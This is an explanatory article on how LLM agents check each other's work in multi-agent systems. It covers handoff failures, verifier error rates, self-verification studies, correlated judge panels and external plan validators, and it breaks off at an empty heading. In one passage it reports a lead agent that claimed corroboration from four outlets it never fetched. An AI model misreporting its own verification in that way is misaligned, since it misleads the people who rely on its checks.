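# How LLM agents check and correct each other's work in multi-agent systems

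## What does it mean for one agent to check another's work?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues the text it receives. It becomes an agent when the software around it lets it act as well as write. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes an LLM agent as having a prompt that sets its instructions, a running record of its conversation, and tools for acting on an environment, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. A multi-agent system is a set of these agents coordinated to work together. Developers use them to split up large tasks, run parts of them in parallel, keep each model's working text short, and combine models with different strengths.

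VeriMAP, a system that Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025) presented in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, divides the work into four roles. The planner splits the task into subtasks, states what each must deliver, and writes the checks. An executor carries out one subtask. A verifier, which can be a program, a model or both, decides whether to accept the executor's output. The coordinator calls executors and verifiers in order, passes outputs along, and triggers a retry or a new plan after a failure. Other systems divide the work under other names. For example, ChatDev, which imitates a software company, has a chief technology officer, a programmer, a reviewer and a tester.

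Suppose a user wants a one-page briefing on a sixty-page report. The planner might set four subtasks: split the report into sections, state each section's key claim in one sentence, list each section's figures, and write the briefing. Stating the claims and listing the figures both require the sections, and the briefing requires the claims and the figures. This plan is a dependency graph, which can be drawn as boxes joined by arrows, with no loops. The coordinator can use the graph to see which subtasks can run at the same time (here, stating the claims and listing the figures) and which have to wait. Every arrow is also a handoff, where one agent's output becomes another agent's input.

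### Three ways a handoff fails

Xu and colleagues distinguish three failures at this point and illustrate two of them with a summarising pipeline much like this one. An executor may return nothing. It may return the right material in the wrong format, such as raw text where the next agent expects JSON, a notation that labels each piece of data. Or it may return something that looks reasonable but isn't what the next agent needs, such as a summary of every paragraph when the planner asked for the key claim.

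A missing output is easy to notice and a few lines of code can test a format, but format errors can still do a lot of damage. *MASLab* (2025), a shared codebase for comparing multi-agent methods, includes an error analysis of AgentVerse, a system that begins by asking a model to name a set number of agents in a fixed format. When AgentVerse used Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, format errors made up 57% of its failures on competition mathematics and 53% on a broad multiple-choice exam. The analysis singled out this case as an outlier, so these figures are not good evidence of how common the problem is.

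The unsuitable output is harder to catch because every sentence in those paragraph summaries may be accurate to the report. The summaries are wrong only because the agent writing the briefing needs one sentence per section, a requirement that comes from the plan. Judging them therefore takes some knowledge of how they will be used, which the executor may not have. VeriMAP, for instance, withholds the overall task from its executors to keep their job small.

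*Maat* (Elina, 2026) describes a small demonstration in which a pricing agent applies a 40% discount and passes its figures to an agent that writes invoices. The contract allows only 10%, but a structural check cannot catch the error because the data are well formed. Without a check against the contract, the invoice goes out. Someone must first write down the 10% limit in a form that such a check can use. The error also becomes harder to recognize the longer it survives, because later agents accept the wrong value and build consistent work on it.

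### How often checking is missing or faulty

The MAST taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues built from records of failed and successful runs, gives the most detailed breakdown. Six experts first read 150 traces (full logs of a run, averaging over 15,000 lines) from five systems and noted the kinds of failure they saw, without a starting list. Three annotators then labelled 15 traces independently and rewrote the definitions until they agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). An LLM, OpenAI's o1, then applied the definitions to 1,642 traces from seven systems that did programming, mathematics and general assistance. It found 77% of the failures that the experts had marked, and 83% of the failures it marked matched theirs.

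The taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three categories. In its latest version, system design accounts for 44.2% of failures, misalignment between agents for 32.3%, and task verification for 23.5%. The verification category breaks down as follows:

| Failure mode | Share of labelled failures |
|---|---|
| Premature termination: the run ends before the agents have met the objective | 6.2% |
| No or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
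| Incorrect verification | 9.1% |

Missing or faulty checks in the narrow sense thus make up 17.3%. The 14 percentages add up to 100 and one run can contain several failures, so these are shares of all labelled failures, not of runs. Counts per run are higher. In 100 runs of MetaGPT, another imitation software company, with the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the annotating model marked missing or incomplete verification 51 times and incorrect verification 32 times. For ChatDev with the same underlying model, the counts were 16 and 12. ChatDev has separate phases for testing and review, which may explain part of the gap.

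Better checking could prevent more than the 17.3% of failures classed as checking errors. For example, disobeying the task specification (11.8% of failures) falls in another category, but a good check at the next handoff might still have stopped the error.

Many of the systems had a verifier, but Cemri and colleagues found that it often made only superficial checks, such as whether code compiles or whether a "TODO" comment remains, even when its prompt asked for thoroughness. One chess program from ChatDev compiled and went through review, but it was unusable because nobody had tested it against the rules of chess. When the researchers changed ChatDev so that a run could end only after the chief technology officer agent confirmed that all reviews were satisfied, its success rate on 32 small programming tasks rose from 25% to 40.6%, or five more tasks. This result is promising, but the sample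 is small.

Most of these traces come from older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) applied MAST to 310 traces of an agent that diagnoses faults in computer infrastructure, run on three newer models. They call incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure across all three, though it also occurred in successful runs. Their agent was not a planner with a team of executors, so the result only partly applies to such teams.

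More recent models do not seem to check each other's work of their own accord. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 2,500 runs with models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents sometimes reran a computation, but the researchers found no run in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. One lead agent cited "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" in its conclusion without having fetched any of the four itself. Verification happened only where the protocol enforced it. Unlike a team under one planner, these agents worked for different people or organisations and kept private files. The study also reports which failures occur without estimating their rates. Still, the results suggest that system designers have to decide where checks take place and what they test.

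### Where a verdict comes from

A verdict on an executor's output can come from four sources, which differ mainly in who sets the standard.

| Source | Standard | In the briefing example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself (self-verification) | Its own reading of the subtask, with no outside evidence | The executor rereads its claims and decides whether they are right |
| A generic second model (generic verifier) | The subtask's instruction and nothing more | Another model sees the instruction and the claims, and judges whether they are right |
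| A check written by the planner (verification function) | What the planner expects of this particular output | Code counts one sentence per section; a judging model tests whether each sentence states a claim |
| A checker outside the language models (external verifier) | A specification or test that comes from elsewhere | A program compares the listed figures with a data file that the report's publisher supplies |

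The misread instruction shows why the standard matters. If the executor misread "summarise the key claim" because it was ambiguous, a second model given only the same words can misread it too. The briefing needs one sentence per section, and the planner, which has that information, can make it a condition of the check.

A planner-written check and an external verifier can look alike, since both may be ordinary code that returns the same result every time. But a language model chose what the planner's check tests. If the planner misunderstood the task, the check will repeat that misunderstanding every time it runs.

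### What an acceptance is worth

A verifier can make two kinds of error. It can accept a wrong output (a false acceptance) or reject a correct one (a false rejection).

Papers use "false positive" in opposite senses. For Xu and colleagues, a positive is a pass, so a false positive is a wrong output that the verifier accepts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) uses the term the same way. For Elina, a positive is an alarm, so a false positive is an objection to a handoff that was fine. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on using agents for economic theory, also uses this second sense and calls a missed error a "false negative". A low false-positive rate can therefore mean either that few bad outputs get through or that the verifier stops few good ones.

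The value of checking depends on how often the verifier rejects right outputs and how often it accepts wrong ones. Suppose an executor is right 60% of the time and a verifier accepts 90% of right outputs. Out of 100 outputs, 60 are right and 54 of those pass. If the verifier also accepts 30% of wrong outputs, 12 of the 40 wrong ones pass. The next agent then receives 66 outputs, of which 54, or 82%, are right. If the verifier instead accepts 90% of wrong outputs, 36 of them pass, and 54 of the 90 accepted outputs are right. That is 60%, the same as the executor's own rate, so the verifier has rejected six right outputs without improving accuracy.

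In general, if the executor is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts right outputs at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, the share of accepted outputs that are right is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

A verifier's acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is right by t/f, the rate at which it accepts correct work divided by the rate at which it accepts incorrect work. In the useful case, this triples the odds from 1.5 to 1 to 4.5 to 1. The verifier accepts 90% of correct work in both cases, so that rate alone isn't enough to judge whether its approval is useful.

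Retrying does not remove the limit. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for independent attempts. Write s for the chance that any one attempt passes, which is the denominator above. After up to N attempts, the chance of ending with an accepted output that is right is

(pt / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The second factor is the chance that something has passed by then, and it approaches 1. The first factor is the share of accepted outputs that are right, and it does not change with N. For the executor above:

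| Wrong outputs accepted | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54% | 79% | 90% | 100% |
| 30% | 54% | 72% | 79% | 82% |
| 90% | 54% | 59% | 60% | 60% |

When the executor gets only one attempt, using any of the three verifiers yields a smaller share of correct outputs than the 60% it produces unchecked, so a rejection helps only if something useful follows it.

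Stroebl and colleagues concluded that, for code, if a strong model's first answer is right more often than a weak model's accepted answers, no number of retries lets the weak model catch up. They considered false rejections less of a problem, because the model can keep generating until a correct output passes. This reasoning holds fully only when the verifier never accepts a wrong output. If the verifier that accepts 30% of wrong outputs passed only half of the right ones, its limit would drop from 82% to 71%.

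The difference grows in plans with several steps. Elina uses a simple model in which every step must succeed and the steps are independent, so their probabilities multiply. Under this model, a three-step plan gives a correct final result 22% of the time if each step succeeds 60% of the time, and 55% of the time if each succeeds 82% of the time. Elina notes that real agents break the independence assumption, since later steps reuse earlier errors.

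Retries also make accepted outputs less reliable, because some subtasks are harder than others. Suppose half of the subtasks have a 90% chance of a right output per attempt and half have a 30% chance. The average is still 60%, and if 30% of wrong outputs are accepted, 82% of the outputs that pass on the first attempt are right. Most subtasks that need a second attempt are hard ones, so only 70% of the outputs that pass on that attempt are right. If every subtask runs until an output passes, 76% of accepted outputs are right overall. Stroebl and colleagues found that programming problems that needed more attempts were also more prone to false acceptances. When they penalized wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with free computation.

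Iyengar shows that repeated attempts at a problem are far from independent. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solves a problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them at least once. The actual solve rates for each problem give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Verifiers also share blind spots. On a related set of problems, a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight judging models, so asking another judge about those answers mostly repeats the mistake.

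## Can an agent check itself, or will any second model do?

The easiest verifier to set up is the model that produced the output, because nobody has to add another model or write any criteria. Several groups reported good results with this approach in 2023. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had one model write an answer, give feedback on it and revise it, repeating until it met a stopping condition. *Reflexion* (Shinn and colleagues, 2023) had an agent write a short reflection on a failed trial and keep it in memory for the next one. However, Reflexion's agents had an outside signal of success, so the results are stronger evidence of how well agents use feedback than of how well they notice errors unaided.

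Later that year, Huang, Chen and colleagues tested models without outside feedback in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). The models struggled to correct their own reasoning, and their answers sometimes got worse. GPT-4 and Llama-2, for example, lost accuracy on grade-school mathematics and common-sense questions, according to a summary in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025).

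### GPT-4 as its own verifier

The most detailed early test came from Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4 100 problems of each of four kinds, all of which a program can check:

- Game of 24: combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24.
- Graph colouring: colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour.
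- Blocksworld: find a sequence of moves that rearranges some blocks into a given arrangement.
- Mystery Blocksworld: solve the same kind of problem with unrelated words in place of the usual names, so that an action might be called "succumb".

GPT-4 guessed answers, then verified and critiqued them itself. After each guess, a separate query asked GPT-4 whether the answer was right and, if not, what was wrong with it. If GPT-4 accepted the answer, the run ended. Otherwise it guessed again, with all the earlier attempts and critiques in its prompt, for up to 15 rounds.

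To find out which role mattered, the researchers replaced GPT-4's verdicts and critiques with those of a sound verifier, a program that never accepts an answer that breaks the problem's rules. The program gave either a verdict alone, the first error it found, or every error. In another test, which they called sampling, GPT-4 received the original prompt on each attempt, with no history or feedback, until the program accepted an answer or the attempts ran out.

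| Percentage solved | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no checking | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 verifies and critiques itself | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Sound verifier, bare verdict | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Sound verifier, first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Sound verifier, all errors | not tested | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Sound verifier, 15 fresh attempts | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
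| Sound verifier, 25 fresh attempts | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

Self-critique lowered the score in three of the four cases. With 100 problems each, the drops on Game of 24 and Mystery Blocksworld are only two and four problems, so the clearest loss is in graph colouring, from 16% to 2%. The verifier's error rates explain much of the pattern:

| GPT-4 as verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
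|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% |

GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, and each rejection forced another guess, which was probably wrong. It also accepted wrong colourings slightly more often than correct ones (6.5% against 4.2%), so its approval was no evidence that a colouring was correct.

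The exception is Blocksworld, where GPT-4 accepted most correct plans and rejected most incorrect ones, and self-critique raised accuracy from 40% to 55%. In Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same logic under different names, GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct plan. Its ability to verify a plan seems to have depended on familiar wording.

The critiques were also unreliable. In graph colouring, they cited links that did not exist and often missed the real violation. In Game of 24, GPT-4 sometimes correctly calculated that an expression equalled 24 and then marked it wrong.

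With a sound verifier, accuracy rose in every case, and the detail of the feedback often made little difference. Telling GPT-4 which two linked points shared a colour worked no better than telling it only that the colouring was wrong. The history of failed attempts also added little, since 15 fresh attempts did about as well overall as 15 rounds in which the model was told only that its answer was wrong. Fresh attempts also give the model less to read, because a prompt that includes all earlier attempts grows with every round, and the total text read grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds.

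However, generating more answers was not enough without a verifier. When the researchers took the most common of 15 answers instead of checking them, the scores were 6%, 14%, 42% and 4%, close to those for a single answer.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from having enough guesses and a sound verifier. They recommend LLM-Modulo, in which models propose answers and external checkers decide whether to accept them. In their Blocksworld tests, however, naming the first error raised accuracy from 60% to 87%, well above the result of even 25 fresh attempts. Detailed feedback can therefore help a lot, at least when it is correct and the model can act on it.

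### What newer models can do

These results come from a 2023 model, and later work reversed some of them. Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, 16 worked examples of planning and let it critique and revise each plan up to ten times. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, its accuracy rose from 49.8% to 85.5%, and to 89.3% when each verdict came from a vote among five separate critiques. Using a sound verifier in the same loop was only slightly more accurate, at 91.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 68% to 89.5% without voting.

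The instructions for the critique made much of the difference. On 1,000 problems with up to seven blocks, the researchers removed parts of the prompt one after another:

| What the critique prompt contained | First plan | After critique |
|---|---|---|
| The domain's rules, plus three steps for each action: look up its preconditions, check them, state the result | 55.7% | 79.5% |
| The three steps, without the rules | 56.0% | 74.4% |
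| Only an instruction to verify each action | 55.2% | 64.0% |
| Only an instruction to verify the plan with step-by-step reasoning | 56.1% | 57.5% |

The same model gained about 24 points with the most explicit instructions and about one point with the vaguest. This is encouraging for planner-written checks, since a planner can also spell out what to test and in what order. Blocksworld is an easy case, though, because its rules are complete and short enough to fit in a prompt. Most remaining errors were false acceptances. False rejections, GPT-4's main problem in graph colouring, were very rare.

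*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz et al., 2026) tested five models on several kinds of task. The largest gains came on SAT, a logic problem that involves finding true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. A second pass removed 66% of the errors on average. Accuracy rose from 76% to 94% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

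The results were weaker on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, a net gain of about one percentage point. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a reasoning benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed slightly more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. On SAT, by contrast, no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. Self-correction helped more on BBEH subtasks where answers were easier to check.

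These experiments compare a first answer with a revised one that used more computation. Stav and colleagues did not test whether fresh attempts with the same amount of computation would have done as well, so some of the gain may come from having a second try. The effect also depends on the method. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) compared self-correction methods on five reasoning benchmarks, with models including GPT-4o. Existing methods often failed to give consistent gains and in most cases lowered accuracy, while the paper's own method did better.

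Training can improve self-verification too. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models that practised judging their own solutions became much more accurate at it. They also recovered more often when given a partly written solution that contained an error. Ordinary reasoning training seems to have a different effect.

### Leniency towards familiar mistakes

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared self-verification with checking by other models, using 37 open models and nine benchmarks. It measured the gain from checking as the share of accepted answers that were right minus the share of all the solver's answers that were right. In the earlier example, where checking raised the share of right outputs from 60% to 82%, the gain would be 22 percentage points.

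The gain from checking was smallest when a model checked itself, somewhat larger when it checked another model from the same family, and largest when it checked a model from a different family. Models were more likely to accept each other's wrong answers when their solutions were more similar. Reasoning training made the Qwen models better at solving problems and at checking models from other families, but also more likely to accept their own errors.

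This may be partly because reasoning models already check themselves as they work. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already looked for errors while writing, the remaining errors are those it is bad at detecting, so another check by the same model will probably miss many of them.

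When a model misses errors in its own work, it is hard to tell whether it is favouring that work or the errors are subtle. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians graded 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to competition problems, mostly at olympiad level. Three models had written the solutions, and each model then judged all of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's errors, so those errors may have been less obvious. Claude Sonnet 4 called most steps correct regardless of which model had written them.

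*Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, deals with this problem by having all six models judge every wrong answer that any of them produced. After adjustment for how lenient each model is in general and how hard its errors are to spot, all six were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models'. This is the strongest evidence here that models are lenient towards their own output, though it comes from a single field. The cause could be shared blind spots or a preference for a familiar style.

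A different model is therefore a better default than the same one, but it also has to be good at the task. Pandit and colleagues found that the weaker verifiers marked almost every step as correct. When judging one step at a time, GPT-5 averaged 87% accuracy across right and wrong steps, while GPT-4.1 averaged 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Verification can also get harder as executors improve. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors by verifiers used in training, cites a model verifier that had no reference answers. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models it was checking grew stronger. A verifier that worked well with one executor may need retesting when a stronger one replaces it.

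### How much does a second opinion add?

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Claude did slightly better when it reviewed the work in a new session, without the conversation that produced it, but the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than Claude in a new session. But the two models found partly different errors, and one review by each caught 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by Claude caught 42.7%.

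The mixed pair did not catch significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so Song cannot tell whether the gain came from using a different model or a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing itself. The experiment is also small, and Song left out one set of Claude's reviews because its origin was uncertain.

Different models share many mistakes, so a panel of them is less reliable than it would be if their mistakes were independent. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues (2025), which found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models had more closely related errors.

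Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If k judges have an average correlation r between their errors, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. With no correlation, nine judges are worth nine votes. The measured correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would never raise this above about 2.6.

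The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. On two related datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although someone choosing a judge in advance might not know which one is best. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time.

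The correct labels in these datasets are the majority views of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the judges' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. But Kohli found a similar figure, 2.0 votes, when the same judges had to pick the better of two responses. This fits Iyengar's finding that judging models share blind spots.

Better instructions may improve checking more than extra judges do. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, reviewed material containing 145 planted errors. They caught only a small fraction under ordinary prompts. Adding one sentence that told them to verify the content roughly doubled the number they caught. Longer reasoning can also help. Pandit and colleagues found that letting gpt-oss-20B, a small open model, reason for longer clearly improved its judgments,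 while a majority vote over as many as 16 quick judgments did not.

### Generic checks inside multi-agent systems

Most of this evidence concerns single answers, not the intermediate outputs that agents pass to each other. *MAS-ProVe* (Venkataramani, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested whether checking those outputs helps by adding verifiers to six existing systems. All the agents ran on GPT-5-Mini. Three of the systems (Debate, AFlow and ADAS) keep the same arrangement of agents for every question, while the other three (MaAS, DyLAN and MAS-Zero) can change it.

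At each checkpoint the system produced three candidates, and the verifier chose the best one to carry forward. The checkpoint came either after every call to an agent or after every iteration, meaning a full round of the system's work. The researchers compared three kinds of verifier:

- a judge, which was GPT-5-Mini itself, comparing the candidates in words
- a reward model, which gives a finished response a numerical score
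- a process reward model, which scores intermediate steps and in this case specialised in mathematics.

None of them had planner-written criteria, so the judge resembles the generic verifier that Xu, Mitra and colleagues used as a baseline for VeriMAP.

The tests used two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, and questions from GAIA, which tests general assistants on tasks such as finding information online. Six systems, three test sets and two kinds of checkpoint give 36 comparisons for each verifier. The published averages work out as follows:

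| Verifier | Comparisons above the unchecked system | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 29 of 36 | +4.1 points |
| Reward model | 22 of 36 | +1.4 points |
| Process reward model | 16 of 36 | −1.5 points |

The judge was clearly the best of the three, but its effect varied across systems. Each cell below gives accuracy without checks, with the judge after every call, and with the judge after every iteration.

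| System | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | GAIA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 74.1 / 81.1 / 72.7 | 61.9 / 63.0 / 53.3 | 31.1 / 30.3 / 32.7 |
| AFlow | 65.7 / 76.4 / 69.4 | 59.7 / 58.3 / 60.4 | 11.5 / 21.7 / 18.6 |
| ADAS | 62.5 / 73.3 / 70.8 | 54.2 / 58.3 / 61.1 | 19.3 / 20.9 / 22.9 |
| MaAS | 76.4 / 80.6 / 77.2 | 58.3 / 61.1 / 68.1 | 21.0 / 26.9 / 31.2 |
| DyLAN | 81.1 / 85.6 / 84.4 | 65.6 / 70.0 / 71.1 | 19.4 / 18.1 / 15.5 |
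| MAS-Zero | 37.8 / 47.8 / 50.0 | 35.6 / 42.2 / 27.8 | 10.5 / 17.4 / 18.0 |

Checking every call beat checking every iteration in nine of these 18 cases and lost in the other nine. Some of the variation is noise. A year of AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth at least three points, and the researchers ran each setting only three times. When the judge checked ADAS after every iteration on AIME 2024, the standard deviation between runs was 15 points, more than the measured gain.

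The uneven results also have more basic causes. The reward models had been trained on the work of single models, not on the mixed outputs of a team. The judge was the same model as the agents, and Venkataramani and colleagues acknowledge that it may have favoured its own way of reasoning. More importantly, a verifier that picks one of three candidates cannot help when all three are wrong.

The results by difficulty fit this last explanation. The checks mostly helped on questions that a system had solved in only some runs, by getting it to solve them in every run. They rarely did this for questions that it had failed every time. In their conference slides, Venkataramani and colleagues conclude that checking improves stability more than capability. A check that can reject all the candidates and trigger a new plan might do better on the hard questions, but this study did not test one.

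Replacing the judge made little difference on average. When the judge checked every call, scores were about two points lower with the older and weaker GPT-4o-mini than with GPT-5-Mini, and less than one point higher with FARE-20B, a model trained specifically to evaluate. Showing the judge the full history of the run was often no better than showing it only the current step, and in MaAS it took about 8,800 tokens (short pieces of text) per question instead of 3,000.

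### When a missing verdict counts as a rejection

A panel of verifiers can also fail for reasons unrelated to judgment. In *VIVA LA VIDA*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) built a team of agents to search for a proof of an open problem about error-correcting codes, which protect messages against interference. No program could check the proofs, so GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all had to approve each one. The team ran for 186 hours at a cost of $5,694 and sent 12 attempts to the panel, which approved none of them.

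In ten of the 12 cases, approval was impossible because the Claude verifier had returned an error or a response that the software could not read, and the system recorded this as a rejection. The panel usually could not accept anything because it combined two rules that each seem cautious, rejecting a proof when a verifier breaks down and rejecting it when any verifier objects. The operators received no warning, and a breakdown looked the same as a real rejection in the logs. Xu, Zheng and Han suggest recording "no verdict" separately and alerting the operators when it happens.

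The panel may still have prevented some serious mistakes. Gemini approved three attempts that GPT-5.4 rejected, and in each one the prover claimed to have solved the problem. With Gemini as the only verifier, the system would have announced a solution three times. A Gemini prover wrote ten of the 12 attempts, so Gemini approved its own work at least once. However, no expert judged the three attempts, so it is not certain that GPT-5.4 was right to reject them.

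Rejections also caused a problem in the library of small proved results that the system kept for its agents to reuse. The system collected these results from reviews as well as from proofs, and 24 of the 93 added during the runs came from reviews of rejected attempts. One had originally corrected a proof's arithmetic, but the library stored it as a standalone fact, without the argument it was meant to refute. About 12% of the library's answers to agents cited at least one result of this kind. The researchers did not measure whether this misled the agents. They suggest labelling such results with the argument they came from, or not collecting results from reviews at all.

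## What does an external verifier add?

For some tasks, a program can check whether an output is right by applying fixed rules. Planning puzzles are the best-studied case because researchers already write them in a machine-readable formal language, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL domain file lists the possible actions, the preconditions that must hold before each action, and each action's effects. A problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal.

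### Checking a plan step by step

For example, in a version of Blocksworld where each action moves one block, C starts on A, while A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. A model proposes moving C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B.

A plan validator goes through the actions in order and keeps a list of the facts that are currently true, such as which blocks are "clear" (have nothing on top of them).

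| Action | Preconditions | Facts removed | Facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move C from A to the table | C is on A; C is clear | C is on A | C is on the table; A is clear |
| Move B from the table onto C | B is on the table; B and C are clear | B is on the table; C is clear | B is on C |
| Move A from the table onto B | A is on the table; A and B are clear | A is on the table; B is clear | A is on B |

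All the preconditions hold when each action's turn comes, and the final list contains both goal facts, so the validator accepts the plan.

Suppose the model had swapped the first two actions. B could go onto C, but C would then have a block on top of it and could not move. The validator would reject the plan at the second action and could report the missing fact, "C is clear". If the model had instead left out the third action, every move would be legal but the plan would fail the goal test.

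Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, write the update as a formula. If s is the set of facts before an action, R the facts it removes and N the facts it adds, the next state is

s′ = (s \ R) ∪ N.

A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold in the state that the earlier actions produce, and the last state satisfies the goal.

The standard program for this is VAL, which dates from 2004. According to *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026), most planning systems built on language models use VAL to filter finished plans, guide repairs or clean up datasets.

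Reasoning models make errors that a validator can catch. *LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) gives three examples from a small world of rooms, doors and objects. OpenAI's o3 tried to pick up a box that it was not facing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to put the box down while facing a door, although the rules require an empty space. DeepSeek's R1 ignored an instruction to get the box into a particular room.

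### What soundness guarantees

A sound verifier accepts no wrong outputs, so every accepted plan is right, however weak the model that proposed it.

"Right" here means right according to the specification. If the Blocksworld rules left out the requirement that a block be clear before it can move, the validator would accept a plan that moves A while C is on top of it. An unnecessary precondition would make the validator reject good plans. In the briefing example, a program can confirm that every listed figure matches the publisher's data file, but not that the file is accurate or that the briefing uses the figures that matter.

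Soundness also does not mean that the system will find a plan. If the model never proposes a valid one, a sound verifier will reject every attempt.

### The LLM-Modulo design

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, set out the full design of LLM-Modulo, the approach that Stechly and colleagues recommend:

1. The model reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. Translators, which can themselves be language models, put the plan into the form that each critic needs.
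3. A bank of critics tests the plan. Hard critics test correctness, such as whether the actions are legal and the resources sufficient. VAL can be one of them. Soft critics judge matters such as style and the user's preferences, and can be language models.
4. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the system can return it. Otherwise a controller combines the critics' reports into a new prompt, and the model tries again.

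A critic's report can be a bare rejection, one error, a full list of errors or a suggested change. The controller can also prompt the model to try a different kind of plan. People help to write the critics' rules once per domain and clarify the request once per problem. They don't take part in the loop itself, because repeatedly prompting the model would take too much of their time, and a person who can recognise the answer may steer the model towards it.

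Kambhampati and colleagues base their case for this design on the claim that language models cannot plan or verify plans by themselves. A model takes the same time to produce each token however hard the question is, so they argue that it cannot be reasoning in a principled way. They think it retrieves something close to plans it has seen. GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 Blocksworld problems but only one of 600 problems in Mystery Blocksworld, which changes the names in a way that makes no difference to an ordinary planning program. If models retrieve plans, there is little reason to expect them to check plans better than they make them, even though checking is usually the easier computation. The results of Stechly and colleagues, from the same research group, support this for GPT-4.

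With VAL's reports as feedback, accuracy rose to 82% on Blocksworld within 15 rounds and to 70% on Logistics, a package-delivery domain. Accuracy reached only about 10% on Mystery Blocksworld because the model rarely proposed a plausible plan.

Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that existing planning programs can be orders of magnitude more efficient than an LLM with critics on the problems those programs can handle. But critics can cover requirements that a planning program's language cannot express, and developers can combine critics more easily than solvers. However, in problems such as planning a space mission, each critic can at best report no problem with the aspect of the plan it checks.

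### A reasoning model in the loop

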